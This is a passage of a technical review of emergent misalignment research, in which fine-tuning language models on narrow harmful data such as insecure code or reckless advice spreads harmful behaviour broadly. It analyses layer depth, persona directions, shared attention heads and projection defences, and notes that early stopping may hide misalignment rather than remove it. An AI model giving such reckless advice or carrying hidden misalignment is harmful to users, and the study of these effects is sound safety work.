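Patching, which restores the original activations at a chosen layer, should have the most effect in the middle layers, after the change has built up but before the rest of the network has used it. If researchers patch an early layer, later layers with fine-tuned weights can recreate the change. If they patch a late layer, the altered activations may already have influenced the answer's tokens through attention. This explanation follows from how transformers work, though Zhao and colleagues did not test it directly.

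Steering an early layer also differs from training one. Early in the network, the steering vector may mostly reflect the wording of the answers. Training can use any early change that makes the later layers produce bad advice. For example, suppose the movement along a persona direction in the middle of the network is

p = 0.1a + 2b

where a and b are two entries of an early activation. The numbers are invented. If unsafe and safe answers differ only in a at the early layer, the steering vector is (1, 0), and adding four times this vector raises p by 0.4. The gradient of p is (0.1, 2), so training to increase p would mostly change b. An early change of the same length, 4, would then raise p by about 8. Steering would make the early layer look unimportant even though training could use it to great effect.

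Updating a model's late layers cannot change the activations of its earlier layers on a fixed text, because those are computed first. Training layers 45 to 47, for example, leaves the activations at layer 24 unchanged. A model trained only in its top layers must therefore produce bad advice from the same middle representation as before. It might do this by making phrases such as "see a doctor" less likely, which would have little effect on its advice about wiring. The middle activations can still change once the model has begun writing a reckless answer, because that answer becomes part of its input.

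This suggests that updates to early layers change behaviour broadly because they move the middle layers towards a reckless persona, while updates to late layers mostly adjust word choice. Experiments show that depth affects the slope, and the architecture prevents weights in late layers from changing activations in earlier layers on a fixed text, but the explanation involving personas and word choice is a guess. Mukherjee and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism, and they caution that the best layer for steering does not explain the effect of training different layers.

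Some of the evidence fits the guess poorly. If the middle layers were the dividing line, updates anywhere before them should spread about equally far, with a drop afterwards. Instead, the slope tends to fall as the trained layers move deeper, apparently even among the early layers. The reading task shows a similar pattern but involves no reckless persona, so at least part of the cause must be more general. A direct test would train only the bottom layers while blocking the persona direction in the middle ones. If the model still learned the medical behaviour but spread it less, the case for the guess would be much stronger.

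Research on editing facts has found a similar mismatch. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines causal tracing, which finds the activations that matter for recalling a fact by corrupting the input and then restoring activations one place at a time. The results were a poor guide to which layer to edit. Once the analysis accounted for the choice of layer, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in how well edits worked.

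### Split-layer tuning and general ability

Researchers have also studied which layers to train so that a model learns a new task without losing its other abilities. In *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared training the bottom 16 layers of Qwen3 models with a split arrangement, in which they trained the bottom 4 layers, then the top 12, and left the middle frozen. The table gives average scores on mathematics, coding and general reasoning after training on either translation or chemistry.

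| Model and training task | Original model | Bottom 16 layers | Bottom 4 and top 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, translation | 42.22 | 39.13 | 41.18 |
| Qwen3-14B, translation | 48.95 | 41.70 | 44.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 42.22 | 42.20 | 42.44 |
| Qwen3-14B, chemistry | 48.95 | 47.28 | 45.87 |

After translation training, the split arrangement preserved general ability better than training the bottom 16 layers did in both models. It also improved their translation, while training the bottom 16 layers made it worse. In the 14-billion-parameter model, both arrangements moved predictions equally far from the original's (a KL divergence of 0.08), so the size of the change does not explain these differences, at least in that model.

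The advantage did not carry over to chemistry. The two arrangements preserved general ability almost equally in the smaller model, and training the bottom 16 layers preserved it better in the larger one. Training those layers also taught both models more chemistry. The best layers to train therefore depend on the task.

Yuan and colleagues measured capability and did not test for misalignment. It is unclear whether their split arrangement would keep a harmful behaviour narrow, because it also includes the bottom layers, from which unsafe advice spread furthest in the experiments on depth.

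## The view that the data and the base model decide

Yuan and colleagues found that the best layers to train differed between translation and chemistry, so the effect of choosing certain layers depended on the training data. A more general view is that breadth depends mainly on the data and on how the original model represents them. If the model represents medical questions and career questions similarly, training on the first will also change its answers to the second. On this view, the data and the model mostly determine the rank and direction of the update, and changing the training method should matter little as long as the model learns the examples equally well.

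### Changing only the learning schedule

Zhang and colleagues tested part of this claim by varying the learning-rate schedule while keeping the data and the model fixed. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Some schedules lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, with or without restarts, after 5, 30 or 80 warm-up steps out of about 300. Others cycled it up and down.

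The researchers then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better alignment than the other. The largest alignment gap among these pairs shows how much a good schedule might help. On a set of harmfulness questions, this gap was 14.4 points out of 100 with 24 questions but only 1.5 with 320. On 200 general user questions it was 4.1 points. The largest of many noisy differences tends to be an overestimate, and adding questions reduces the noise, so most of the apparent benefit on the small sets was probably chance. Training loss predicted alignment much better than the schedule did, with a correlation of 0.84 on the 320 questions, and the runs that fitted the bad advice best were the least aligned.

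This is good evidence that the schedule matters little, but weaker evidence about other features of training. All the runs minimised the same loss from the same starting point with the same kind of update, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may not have reached meaningfully different solutions. The search also used only one training set, so it cannot show that the data matter.

### Predicting which questions go wrong

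If the original model's representations determine breadth, it should be possible to predict before any fine-tuning which questions will get harmful answers afterwards. Zhang and colleagues ran the original model on each test question and recorded its last-layer activations before it wrote an answer. They projected the activations onto 150 random directions and squared the results. A linear regression used these 150 numbers to predict how harmless the answers would be after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fit, R² was between 0.22 and 0.52, depending on the training set, the questions and the activations used. When they shuffled the harmlessness scores, R² fell to about zero.

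The activations therefore contain information about which questions will get bad answers. But some questions leave more room for a harmful answer whatever the training data. A request for investment ideas, for example, leaves more room than a request to summarise a mathematical passage. The regression may mostly detect this difference. The difference cannot fully explain which questions get bad answers, though, because the pattern of good and bad answers across 24 questions changed somewhat with the training set.

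*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* includes the training data in the prediction. It defines the distance of a test prompt x from the training set as

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

Here h(x) is the original model's activation at the last token of the prompt, and μ is the average activation over the training prompts. The researchers measured this distance for 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of user conversations. To exclude prompts that give no opportunity for a harmful answer, they had kept only those that a small model answered harmfully when told to be evil.

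After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training set tended to receive more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set. Before fine-tuning it was only −0.07, though this is a weak control if the original models gave too few harmful answers for any pattern to appear. Distance may also partly measure how open-ended a prompt is, because open-ended prompts were closer to the three sets of bad advice. Open-endedness was not strongly related to distance from the insecure code set, so it cannot explain the result there.

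The figure of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages. Averaging 20 independent scores cuts the variance of the noise to a twentieth. If the correlation for single prompts is r and the relation is linear, the correlation between group averages has a size of about

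R = r/√(r² + (1 − r²)/20)

An R of 0.73 then requires an r of only about 0.23, so distance would explain about 5% of the variation between individual prompts. The researchers also reported the best layer for each combination, which raises R further, though the relation held at many layers. Distance is useful for comparing groups of prompts but predicts poorly for individual prompts.

When the researchers added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, the harmfulness of the answers to a single question varied by more than 50 points on average, although the question's meaning had barely changed. Distance did not predict these differences either, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12. A direction fitted to predict harmfulness from the original model's activations did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. However, fitting it requires scores from the fine-tuned model,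 so it cannot be used to forecast the result of a new fine-tune.

The same paper argues that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. In four models trained on insecure code, the correlation with distance averaged −0.75 on unfiltered prompts. When the researchers instead told the original models to be evil, it averaged −0.08 but varied widely between models. It was −0.66 for OLMo, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma. Prompting and fine-tuning can therefore produce different patterns, but a persona that fine-tuning activates more strongly on some prompts than on others would also produce a correlation with distance.

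### Similar prompts and similar activation shifts

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether prompts with similar activations before fine-tuning had similar activation shifts during it. They found the 128 directions in which the training prompts' activations varied most, and measured how much of each test prompt's activation lay within them. They then measured how well the main components of the training prompts' activation shifts could reconstruct the test prompt's shift.

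Test prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts also shifted more like them. At the last token of the prompt, a curve fitted to this relation explained about 84% of the variation at layer 32 of 64, and 26% at the final layer. With random directions in place of the training prompts' directions, it explained only 3% to 4%. The relation was much weaker when the researchers averaged over all tokens in the prompt: the curve explained 25% at layer 32 and 18% at the final layer. So the best evidence comes from one token position at one middle layer, and only from LoRA models.

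### Changing the data

Correlations between prompts cannot establish that similarity causes the spread. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tests this more directly by changing the format of the training data while keeping the content. For example, the researchers turned a false answer about eligibility to donate blood into a coding task with fields for exercise and supplements. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. In every model and dataset they tested, the code version caused less misalignment than the advice version, by an average of 52.5%. This fits the view that similarity matters, because most of the general test questions are closer in form to requests for advice. But some of the difference could come from models answering in code, which judges rarely mark as misaligned.

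Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the subject of a prompt from its task. They built 12 training sets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment generally spread more to prompts that shared the training set's task than to prompts that shared its subject. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the spread of unsafe advice from one subject to another, always within the task of giving advice, so their measure of breadth may cover only the kind of spread that happens more easily.

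Askin and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining by training a small model from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid answers, one of which stood for misaligned behaviour. They varied how common this answer was in pretraining, trained the model to prefer the other, and then fine-tuned it on the "misaligned" answer in one subject. For the hardest task, raising the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% increased the spread to other subjects from about 7% to 15%. For the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%. Pretraining can therefore change how far the same fine-tuning spreads, although neither answer in this artificial setting was harmful.

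The similarity of the prompts does not explain how easily their language models recovered. Fine-tuning on good answers from almost any combination of subject and task reduced misalignment to nearly zero, whatever data had caused it. If similarity determined the breadth of every change, good tutoring data should have reduced misalignment mainly in tutoring. Askin and colleagues suggest that earlier safety training may make it easier to restore aligned behaviour than to induce misaligned behaviour. In that case, the base model's training history would matter more than the similarity of the prompts.

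Another experiment by Askin and colleagues shows that "the data" can mean either the text a model reads or what it learns to predict. In ordinary fine-tuning, the text determines both, but in distillation a student model can read one text while learning to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. The researchers kept the prompts fixed and used teachers that they had misaligned on either medical tutoring or sports summaries.

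| Teacher misaligned on | Answers written by the medical-tutoring model | Answers written by the sports-summary model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Sports summaries | 12.8% | 16.4% |

The figures are the student's average misalignment rates on four kinds of prompt. These rates changed a lot with the teacher but little with the text. A version of the data view that considers only the text therefore leaves out most of what determines the student's behaviour, which depends on the predictions the student learns to make about that text.

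### Four harmful training sets

The content of the training examples could affect breadth because some content is more openly harmful. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by rating the explicit harmfulness of four training sets and fully fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on each. They also measured the loss slope along the persona direction described earlier in the fine-tuned models.

| Training set | Explicit harmfulness | Misaligned answers | Size of the loss slope |
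|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% | 0.106 |

Among the three advice datasets, the more explicitly harmful ones caused less misalignment, so explicit harmfulness does not explain how the datasets rank by misalignment. The loss slope ranks all four correctly, which suggests that misalignment depends on how useful the persona remains for predicting the examples.

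With only four datasets, however, a measure unrelated to misalignment would order them correctly by chance one time in 24. Each misalignment rate averages the base and instruction-tuned models, with only one training run for each, so the order of the sports and financial results could easily reverse in new runs.

Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning is some of the best evidence against a strong form of the data view, because the breadth of behaviour change differed even though the insecure code and the original model were the same.

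### Differences between models and early stopping

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how much the base model matters by fine-tuning 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They used the same LoRA rank and scale for every model, and trained a second copy of each on secure code. Both copies completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model counted as emergently misaligned only if the insecure copy scored significantly worse than the secure copy, which separates the effect of insecure code from any general damage from fine-tuning.

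Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this standard in both training runs, and three more models met it in one. Larger models were generally more affected, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the difference in scores. The researchers set the learning rate separately for each model, though, so size was not the only thing that varied.

Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models, which is strong evidence that the data matter. The figure of 2 in 12 therefore applies to insecure code, not to emergent misalignment in general. Part of the difference may come from the test, because some of its sentences concern human safety, which is close to the subject of reckless medical advice.

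The researchers also saved each model every five steps and looked for the latest checkpoint at which the insecure copy was not significantly worse than the secure one. In five of the seven code runs with misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task by that checkpoint, and in the other two it had learned 75% and 87%. With medical advice, misalignment appeared when the models had learned about 39% of the task on average, and none could reach 90% without it. How well early stopping works therefore depends on the training data.

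These results do not show that early stopping removes misalignment completely. A sample of 720 answers may be too small to reveal a small difference, and the researchers used the same test to choose the checkpoint and to judge it. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, so some of the misalignment may have been hidden rather than removed.

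### Response length and changes inside the adapter

Features of the data that have little to do with meaning can also affect the result. Rao and colleagues found that a misaligned model's apparently lasting recovery depended on the safe training answers being longer than the risky ones. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases, on risky, then safe, then risky financial advice, and also ran the opposite order. Every phase used the same 6,000 questions, each of which had one risky and one safe answer. During training, they repeatedly sampled 50 answers to each of the eight standard questions.

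The apparent recovery occurred with both a single rank-one adapter and rank-32 adapters throughout the network. Longer answers contain more tokens, so the safe phase may have involved more training. Rao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Rao and colleagues also looked for signs of misalignment in the adapter's weights. Turner and colleagues had reported a sudden change in the direction of a rank-one adapter. To detect one, Rao and colleagues took the adapter vector v at step t and calculated

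cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

The result is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line and +1 if it turns back on itself. The rank-one adapter had a sharp peak near step 200 of the first phase, but the later phases had many peaks and troughs whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Gradient size was no more reliable. The researchers also say the first peak did not match the rise in misalignment, but this comparison is weak because the misalignment rates they cite are from the rank-32 adapters.

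The experiments therefore give good reason not to use a turn in the adapter's weights as a warning sign. They are not evidence against persona directions in general, because Rao and colleagues did not measure activations along one.

### Similarity and direction as two descriptions of one change

Researchers who stress geometry can accept most of these findings. A rank-one adapter adds b(a·x), and training tends to move a towards the average training activation, as explained earlier. Suppose that a ends up as a positive multiple of this average, so that a = cμ. If the distance d(x) is measured on the same activations that the adapter reads, then

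b(a·x) = c‖μ‖‖x‖(1 − d(x))b

If activations on different prompts have similar lengths, the amount of b that the adapter adds falls linearly with distance. Distance would then predict misalignment because it predicts how far the update moves the model along b. The link between overlapping prompts and similar activation shifts has the same explanation. In this simple case, the similarity of the data and the geometry of the update describe the same change.

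Prompt similarity helps to explain where a change appears, but the answers in the training data determine what kind of change it is. The insecure-code and secure-code training sets contain the same requests, so they are equally far from any test prompt when distance depends only on prompts. Yet only the insecure code causes much misalignment. A complete explanation also has to cover why the insecure code pushes the model along b rather than some other direction, which depends on what the original model learned.

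Researchers could distinguish between the two accounts by adding a fixed amount of a persona direction to the original model on every prompt. If distance matters only because it controls how much of the direction fine-tuning adds, misalignment should no longer fall with distance from the training set. If it still falls, either similarity also affects misalignment in some other way, or prompts closer to the training set are easier to answer harmfully. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by repeating the analysis with distances from an unrelated training set.

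The more practical test is to forecast breadth before training. Using only the original model, researchers would measure how similar several new datasets are to the test questions, and the loss slope along a persona direction. They would then train on each dataset at several ranks and in different layers, and compare runs that had learned the training behaviour equally well. If the data and base model decide breadth, the same forecast for each dataset should work for every method. Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison of early and late layers already suggests that it would not, at least for unsafe advice, because breadth differed greatly between runs with the same data, model and in-domain rate.

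## Do different fine-tuning runs find one direction or several?

Using one persona direction to forecast the effects of every dataset assumes that different harmful datasets push a model in the same direction. If each dataset has its own direction, a forecast or safeguard based on one misaligned model may fail on another. The two most detailed sets of measurements seem to support opposite conclusions.

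Nadaf compared three of Turner and colleagues' models, which are copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with separate adapters for bad medical, financial and sports advice. He scored how closely their activation shifts agreed. After he removed one direction common to the shifts, the score was 0.90, ranging from 0.84 to 0.94 across the 24 layers he measured. Random adapters of matching size scored 0.11 after the same correction.

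Drake and Eberstadt compared the persona directions of four training sets in Qwen2.5-32B. After a rescaling called whitening, the cosines between them ranged from 0.03 to 0.27. Directions from runs on insecure code that differed only in their random seed had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that each training set has a largely distinct direction, though the directions share a small and uneven part.

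### Activation shifts and contrasts between answers

Both results can be correct because Nadaf's activation shifts include everything that fine-tuning changed, while Drake and Eberstadt's persona directions capture only the contrast between misaligned and aligned answers. That contrast made up only about 1% of the squared length of the shift in their LoRA model. If two shifts agreed in everything except that 1%, their cosine similarity would still be 0.99.

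Nadaf's correction for a common direction should reduce this problem, but the score was 0.90 before and after it, so the shifts share much more than that one direction. Random adapters are also a lenient baseline because they are untrained and cannot share the side effects of learning to give short, confident advice. Models trained on good advice about the same three subjects would be a fairer comparison, but Turner and colleagues released a matching set of good advice only for medicine.

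Drake and Eberstadt's directions have a different weakness, because they may partly reflect the topics of the answers used to compute them. Each direction comes from between 38 and 177 misaligned answers written by the misaligned models. A model trained on financial advice might express its misalignment through reckless schemes for making money, and one trained on sports advice through physical danger. Directions computed from separate halves of the answers agreed almost perfectly (a reliability of 0.98). This rules out sampling error but not an effect of topic, since a topic that recurs throughout one model's answers would appear in both halves.

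Nadaf's subspaces from the original model avoid this, because the model reads identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker. For two subspaces of dimension k with orthonormal bases U and V, the overlap is

overlap = (1/k)‖UᵀV‖²

The reported 0.513 is an average of squared cosines, so it corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.72, or an angle of about 45°. The six pairs of subjects ranged from 0.479 to 0.545. But even if the subjects have similar subspaces in the original model, training on each subject may not move the model along the directions those subspaces share.

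### How whitening changes a cosine

Whitening corrects for the way activations concentrate in a few dimensions, which raises the cosines between unrelated directions. It rescales the space so that ordinary activations vary equally in every direction. In its usual form, the whitened cosine is

cos_w(u, v) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u · vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations.

Suppose that the financial direction is (1.15, 1, 0) and the sports direction is (1.15, 0, 1). They share only the first entry. Their dot product is 1.15², or 1.32, and each has a squared length of 2.32, so their cosine is 0.57. If we delete the shared entry, the cosine drops to zero.

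Drake and Eberstadt measured a similar fall for financial and sports advice, from a cosine of 0.57 before whitening to 0.04 after it. Whitening divides each entry by how much ordinary activations vary along that axis, so it can make the shared part count for little without removing it. If ordinary activations vary 5.6 times as much along the first axis as along the others, the example vectors become about (0.21, 1, 0) and (0.21, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.04.

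Whether the raw or the whitened cosine is more informative depends on what the later layers do with the part the two directions share. If they turn it into misaligned answers, the two directions cause much the same misbehaviour, and the whitened cosine hides this. If the shared part only reflects something like the answers being in fluent prose, the raw cosine is misleading. Cosines can't distinguish these cases, so we need experiments that add, remove or swap parts of the directions.

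Drake and Eberstadt also compared persona directions from the base and instruction-tuned versions of the model. Whitening reduced the cosine between them from about 0.80 to about 0.31. The whitened cosine between the insecure-code and medical directions is almost as high, at 0.27, so it is weak evidence that those two training sets have different directions. The other five pairs have cosines of 0.03 to 0.12, well below 0.31, though all six pairs are above the level for directions unrelated to misalignment.

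The agreement between seeds is also a limited baseline, because it was measured only for LoRA training on insecure code. LoRA was used there because full fine-tuning on insecure code produced too little misalignment to define a direction. The other three directions come from full fine-tuning. This difference in method probably does not explain the low cosines, since the most similar pair, code and medical advice, combines the two methods, while financial and sports advice, both from full fine-tuning, are among the least similar.

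### Advice and code

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, reported raw cosines mostly above 0.8 between directions from different training sets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* challenges how general this result is. It compares the same kind of direction across models trained on either advice or code, and reports high cosines only between directions from training data in a conversational format. The table compares that paper's raw cosines in OLMo 3.1 32B with the other two measurements.

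| Pair of subjects | Subspace overlap (Nadaf) | Whitened cosine (Drake and Eberstadt) | Raw cosine (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and code | 0.479 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Medicine and finance | 0.479 to 0.545 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Finance and code | 0.479 to 0.545 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Finance and sports | 0.545 | 0.04 | – |

The measurements differ even on which pairs are most alike. Medicine and code are the most similar pair for Drake and Eberstadt, and the least similar pair for the other two. The models, texts and metric all differ between the columns, so we can't identify the cause from the table. Advice datasets may share a large component related to giving advice, which would raise their raw cosines, and whitening would reduce that component's effect.

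Results from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in the same paper support the idea that format matters. The direction from bad medical advice had an average cosine of 0.80 with the direction from unpopular aesthetic preferences, which are a different subject but also ordinary conversation. The medical direction's cosine with the direction from the same advice rewritten as code was only 0.46. Rewriting the aesthetic preferences as code lowered their direction's cosine with the medical direction to −0.12. A direction taken from a misaligned model therefore depends heavily on the form of the model's training data, and similar directions from three advice datasets are weak evidence of one direction for all misalignment.

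### Comparing the weights

Researchers can also compare the weight updates themselves, but they cannot simply compare the two LoRA matrices from different runs. As *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) explains, any invertible matrix R gives

ΔW = BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

Two runs can learn the same update with very different matrices. For example, doubling B and halving A leaves the update unchanged. The paper therefore compares the subspaces that the columns span, using the same overlap formula as Nadaf.

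Comparing complete updates avoids the problem, but we need to know what cosine similarities to expect. In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026), updates from separate runs on the same task and original model had an average cosine of 0.424. For different tasks on the same model, the average was about 0.014. A low cosine between two weight updates is therefore normal, and even repeated training on one task gives only moderate agreement. These tasks did not involve misalignment.

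According to Nadaf, *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (Arturi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that different narrow tasks update overlapping low-rank subspaces of the weights in misaligned models. Nadaf's own evidence is consistent with this. He trained a new adapter and compared its B matrices with the eight weight-space directions he had built from the three advice models for his curvature tests. The subspace spanned by those directions contained 17.1% of the matrices' squared size, about a hundred times the 0.16% expected by chance.

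This result is good evidence that separate runs write in similar directions, but weaker evidence that different training sets do. The new adapter was trained on risky financial advice, and one of the three models that defined the subspace was also trained on financial advice, so the overlap could come mostly from that model. As with the curvature tests, there was no comparison with harmless fine-tunes, so some of the overlap may occur whatever the training data.

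The direction that an adapter writes can also differ from the one that separates misaligned from aligned answers later in the model. In Nadaf's account of the 2025 paper by Soligo and colleagues, the cosine between a rank-one adapter's output vector and the difference-of-means direction was 0.04, but the resulting differences in activations had a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. Two runs could therefore write different vectors and still produce similar later activations, so comparing the vectors could suggest less similarity than comparing the activations.

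### Shared attention heads

Separate runs might also rely on the same components of the network. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* tests this for attention heads, the units within each layer that carry information between token positions. The researchers trained three LoRA versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the medical, financial and sports advice, and found a misalignment direction for each at layer 23 of 36. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this turned the original's activations towards that direction.

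Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five for all three models. If each top five were drawn at random from the 368 candidates, the expected number of heads common to all three would be 5 × (5/368)², or about 0.001, so the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. But some heads may respond strongly to any fine-tuning, and ruling this out would require a ranking from a model trained on good advice. The researchers also used the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model, to define all three directions, which makes agreement more likely.

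To test whether the heads affect behaviour, the researchers replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's own top five heads with those of the original model while the fine-tuned model wrote answers. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
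| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent, and each selected set reduced misalignment more than any of the ten random sets did. The effect is much less specific in the medical model, where random heads account for about a third of the reduction. Each figure comes from only nine prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. Still, a few heads out of several hundred clearly account for much of the misalignment in the financial and sports models.

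### Exchanging parts between models

If separately trained models use the same mechanism, a part from one should work in another. The same researchers tested this by inserting the outputs of the three shared heads from one model into another. They measured the effect using the relative probability of fixed misaligned and aligned answers, and expressed it as a percentage of the effect of the second model's own heads. A value of 100% means the borrowed outputs worked as well as the model's own.

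The six exchanges recovered between 59% and 119% on average. Medical heads were the weakest substitute in the financial model, while sports heads had a slightly larger effect in the medical model than its own heads did. This is direct evidence that the heads serve a shared function across the three advice datasets. But it comes from only nine pairs of answers, and the researchers did not test whether a model with heads from another model writes misaligned answers.

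Training on one subject can also affect answers on another. In Nadaf's experiments, training on financial advice raised the margin in favour of misaligned answers to medical questions by 51 natural-log units, and training on medical advice raised the financial margin by 11. Some of this increase may be a general effect of fine-tuning, because a mixture of harmless datasets also raised his broader margin by 38 units.

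Removing a direction is a stricter test, and the results depend on the datasets. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reports that Soligo and colleagues (2025) suppressed misalignment in one model using a direction from another. But when Drake and Eberstadt projected the insecure-code direction out of a model trained on bad medical advice, the misalignment remained. Projecting out the model's own direction did reduce it, so the method can work.

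Two directions that only partly overlap could also produce this failure. If two unit directions have cosine c, projecting out one removes a fraction c² of the movement along the other. That is 64% for a cosine of 0.8, but about 7% for a cosine of 0.27, which is too little to notice in 800 answers. The cosine of 0.27 between the code and medical-advice directions was calculated after whitening, while projection acts on the raw activations, so the true fraction could be larger. The test is therefore strong evidence against nearly identical directions, but only weak evidence against a modest overlap.

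*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports a more surprising result for the same pair of datasets in OLMo. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 15.28%. The two directions had a cosine similarity near zero, so we would not expect the rate to fall, but that does not explain why it rose. The researchers do not compare this result with removing a random direction, so the increase might not be specific to insecure code.

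The exchanges and removals suggest that the advice datasets share a mechanism and that insecure code works at least partly through a different one. This fits the raw cosines better than the whitened ones, under which financial advice is almost as different from sports advice as it is from code. But the successful exchanges and the failed removals used different methods and models, which could instead explain the difference in results.

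### Spreading bad data over four subjects

Nadaf also tested for a shared structure by varying how the bad data was spread across subjects. If bad examples from several subjects affect the same representation of the speaker, they might reinforce one another when the model trains on them together. He kept the total at about 230,000 training tokens and divided them equally among insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice.

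He compared this mixture with two controls. The first was a merged model, for which he trained four adapters separately, each on a quarter of the tokens, and added their weight updates together. The second was a mixture of four harmless datasets with the same total size. The table gives the average rise in log-probability over the original model, in natural-log units.

| Model | Misaligned answers | Aligned answers | Margin |
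|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the bad mixture | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| Four bad adapters added together | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Trained on the harmless mixture | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

On misaligned answers alone, joint training produced a rise 12.6 units larger than adding the adapters did. Nadaf had chosen this as his main measure before the experiment, and he concludes that spreading bad data over more subjects strengthens its effect. On the full margin, however, joint training came out 9.2 units lower, because it also made the aligned answers much more likely, for reasons Nadaf could not identify.

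The difference from the harmless mixture has the same sign on both measures, at 13.0 and 6.3 units. This shows that bad data has an effect beyond that of varied data, but not that the four subjects reinforce one another. Only the comparison with the added adapters tests for reinforcement, and its result depends on the measure. The sampled answers don't settle the question either. The four-subject mixture gave 26.9% misaligned answers, against an average of 15.4% after training on one subject, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.15). A mixture of only code and financial advice gave 41.0%.

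The experiment does show that spreading the data need not weaken its effect. Training on a quarter of the tokens from one subject raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 109 to 123 units, about as much as training on the full amount. But this would be true whether each subject had its own direction or all four shared one.

### What would settle the question

The disagreement has lasted partly because no one has applied the different measurements to the same models. A decisive experiment would train several model families on each of the four harmful datasets, with several seeds and matching harmless data. Researchers would then compute activation shifts and persona directions on the same texts, and report both raw and whitened cosines for every pair of runs.

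Another test would be to project each run's direction out of the models from every other run. Runs on the same data with different seeds would show how well removal can work when the direction is the same, and removing random directions that account for as much of the activations would show the effect of general damage. If all runs share one direction, removal should work about as well between datasets as between seeds. If each dataset has its own direction, removal should work only between seeds. If the direction depends on the data's format, directions from the advice models should work on other advice models but not on the code models.

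The most useful version of the experiment would split each direction into the part it shares with the others and the part specific to its dataset, then remove each part separately. This would show whether the shared part, which whitening shrinks from 0.57 to 0.04, causes misalignment across the datasets or only reflects a feature their text has in common.

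## Does removing the shared direction keep a change narrow?

If a persona direction makes a behaviour change broad, a model that cannot use that direction during training should learn only the narrow behaviour. Several groups have tested this by projecting directions out of a model's activations or weights, and others by adding a penalty to the training loss. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) penalised a few features linked to misalignment. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that do not target a particular persona direction.

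The table lists the main results. The groups used different models, training data and questions, so the rates are comparable only within a row.

| Intervention | When it acts | What it acts on | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (Nadaf) | During training | Activations | 27.7% to 0.0% |
| Projection (Drake and Eberstadt) | During training | Activations | 4.75% to 1.6% |
| Steering away (Drake and Eberstadt) | During training | Activations | 24.2% to 49.7% |
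| Projection (Nadaf) | During training | Weight gradient | 26.7% to 26.6% |
| Feature blocking (Ustaomeroglu and Qu) | During training | Loss | 93% lower on average |
| KL penalty (Kaczér and colleagues) | During training | Loss | Substantially lower |
| Projection (Nadaf) | After training | Activations | 27.9% to 17.7% |
| Projection (Drake and Eberstadt) | After training | Activations | 21.4% to 9.8% |
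| Three edits (Nadaf) | After training | Weights | No clear reduction |

### Projection during training

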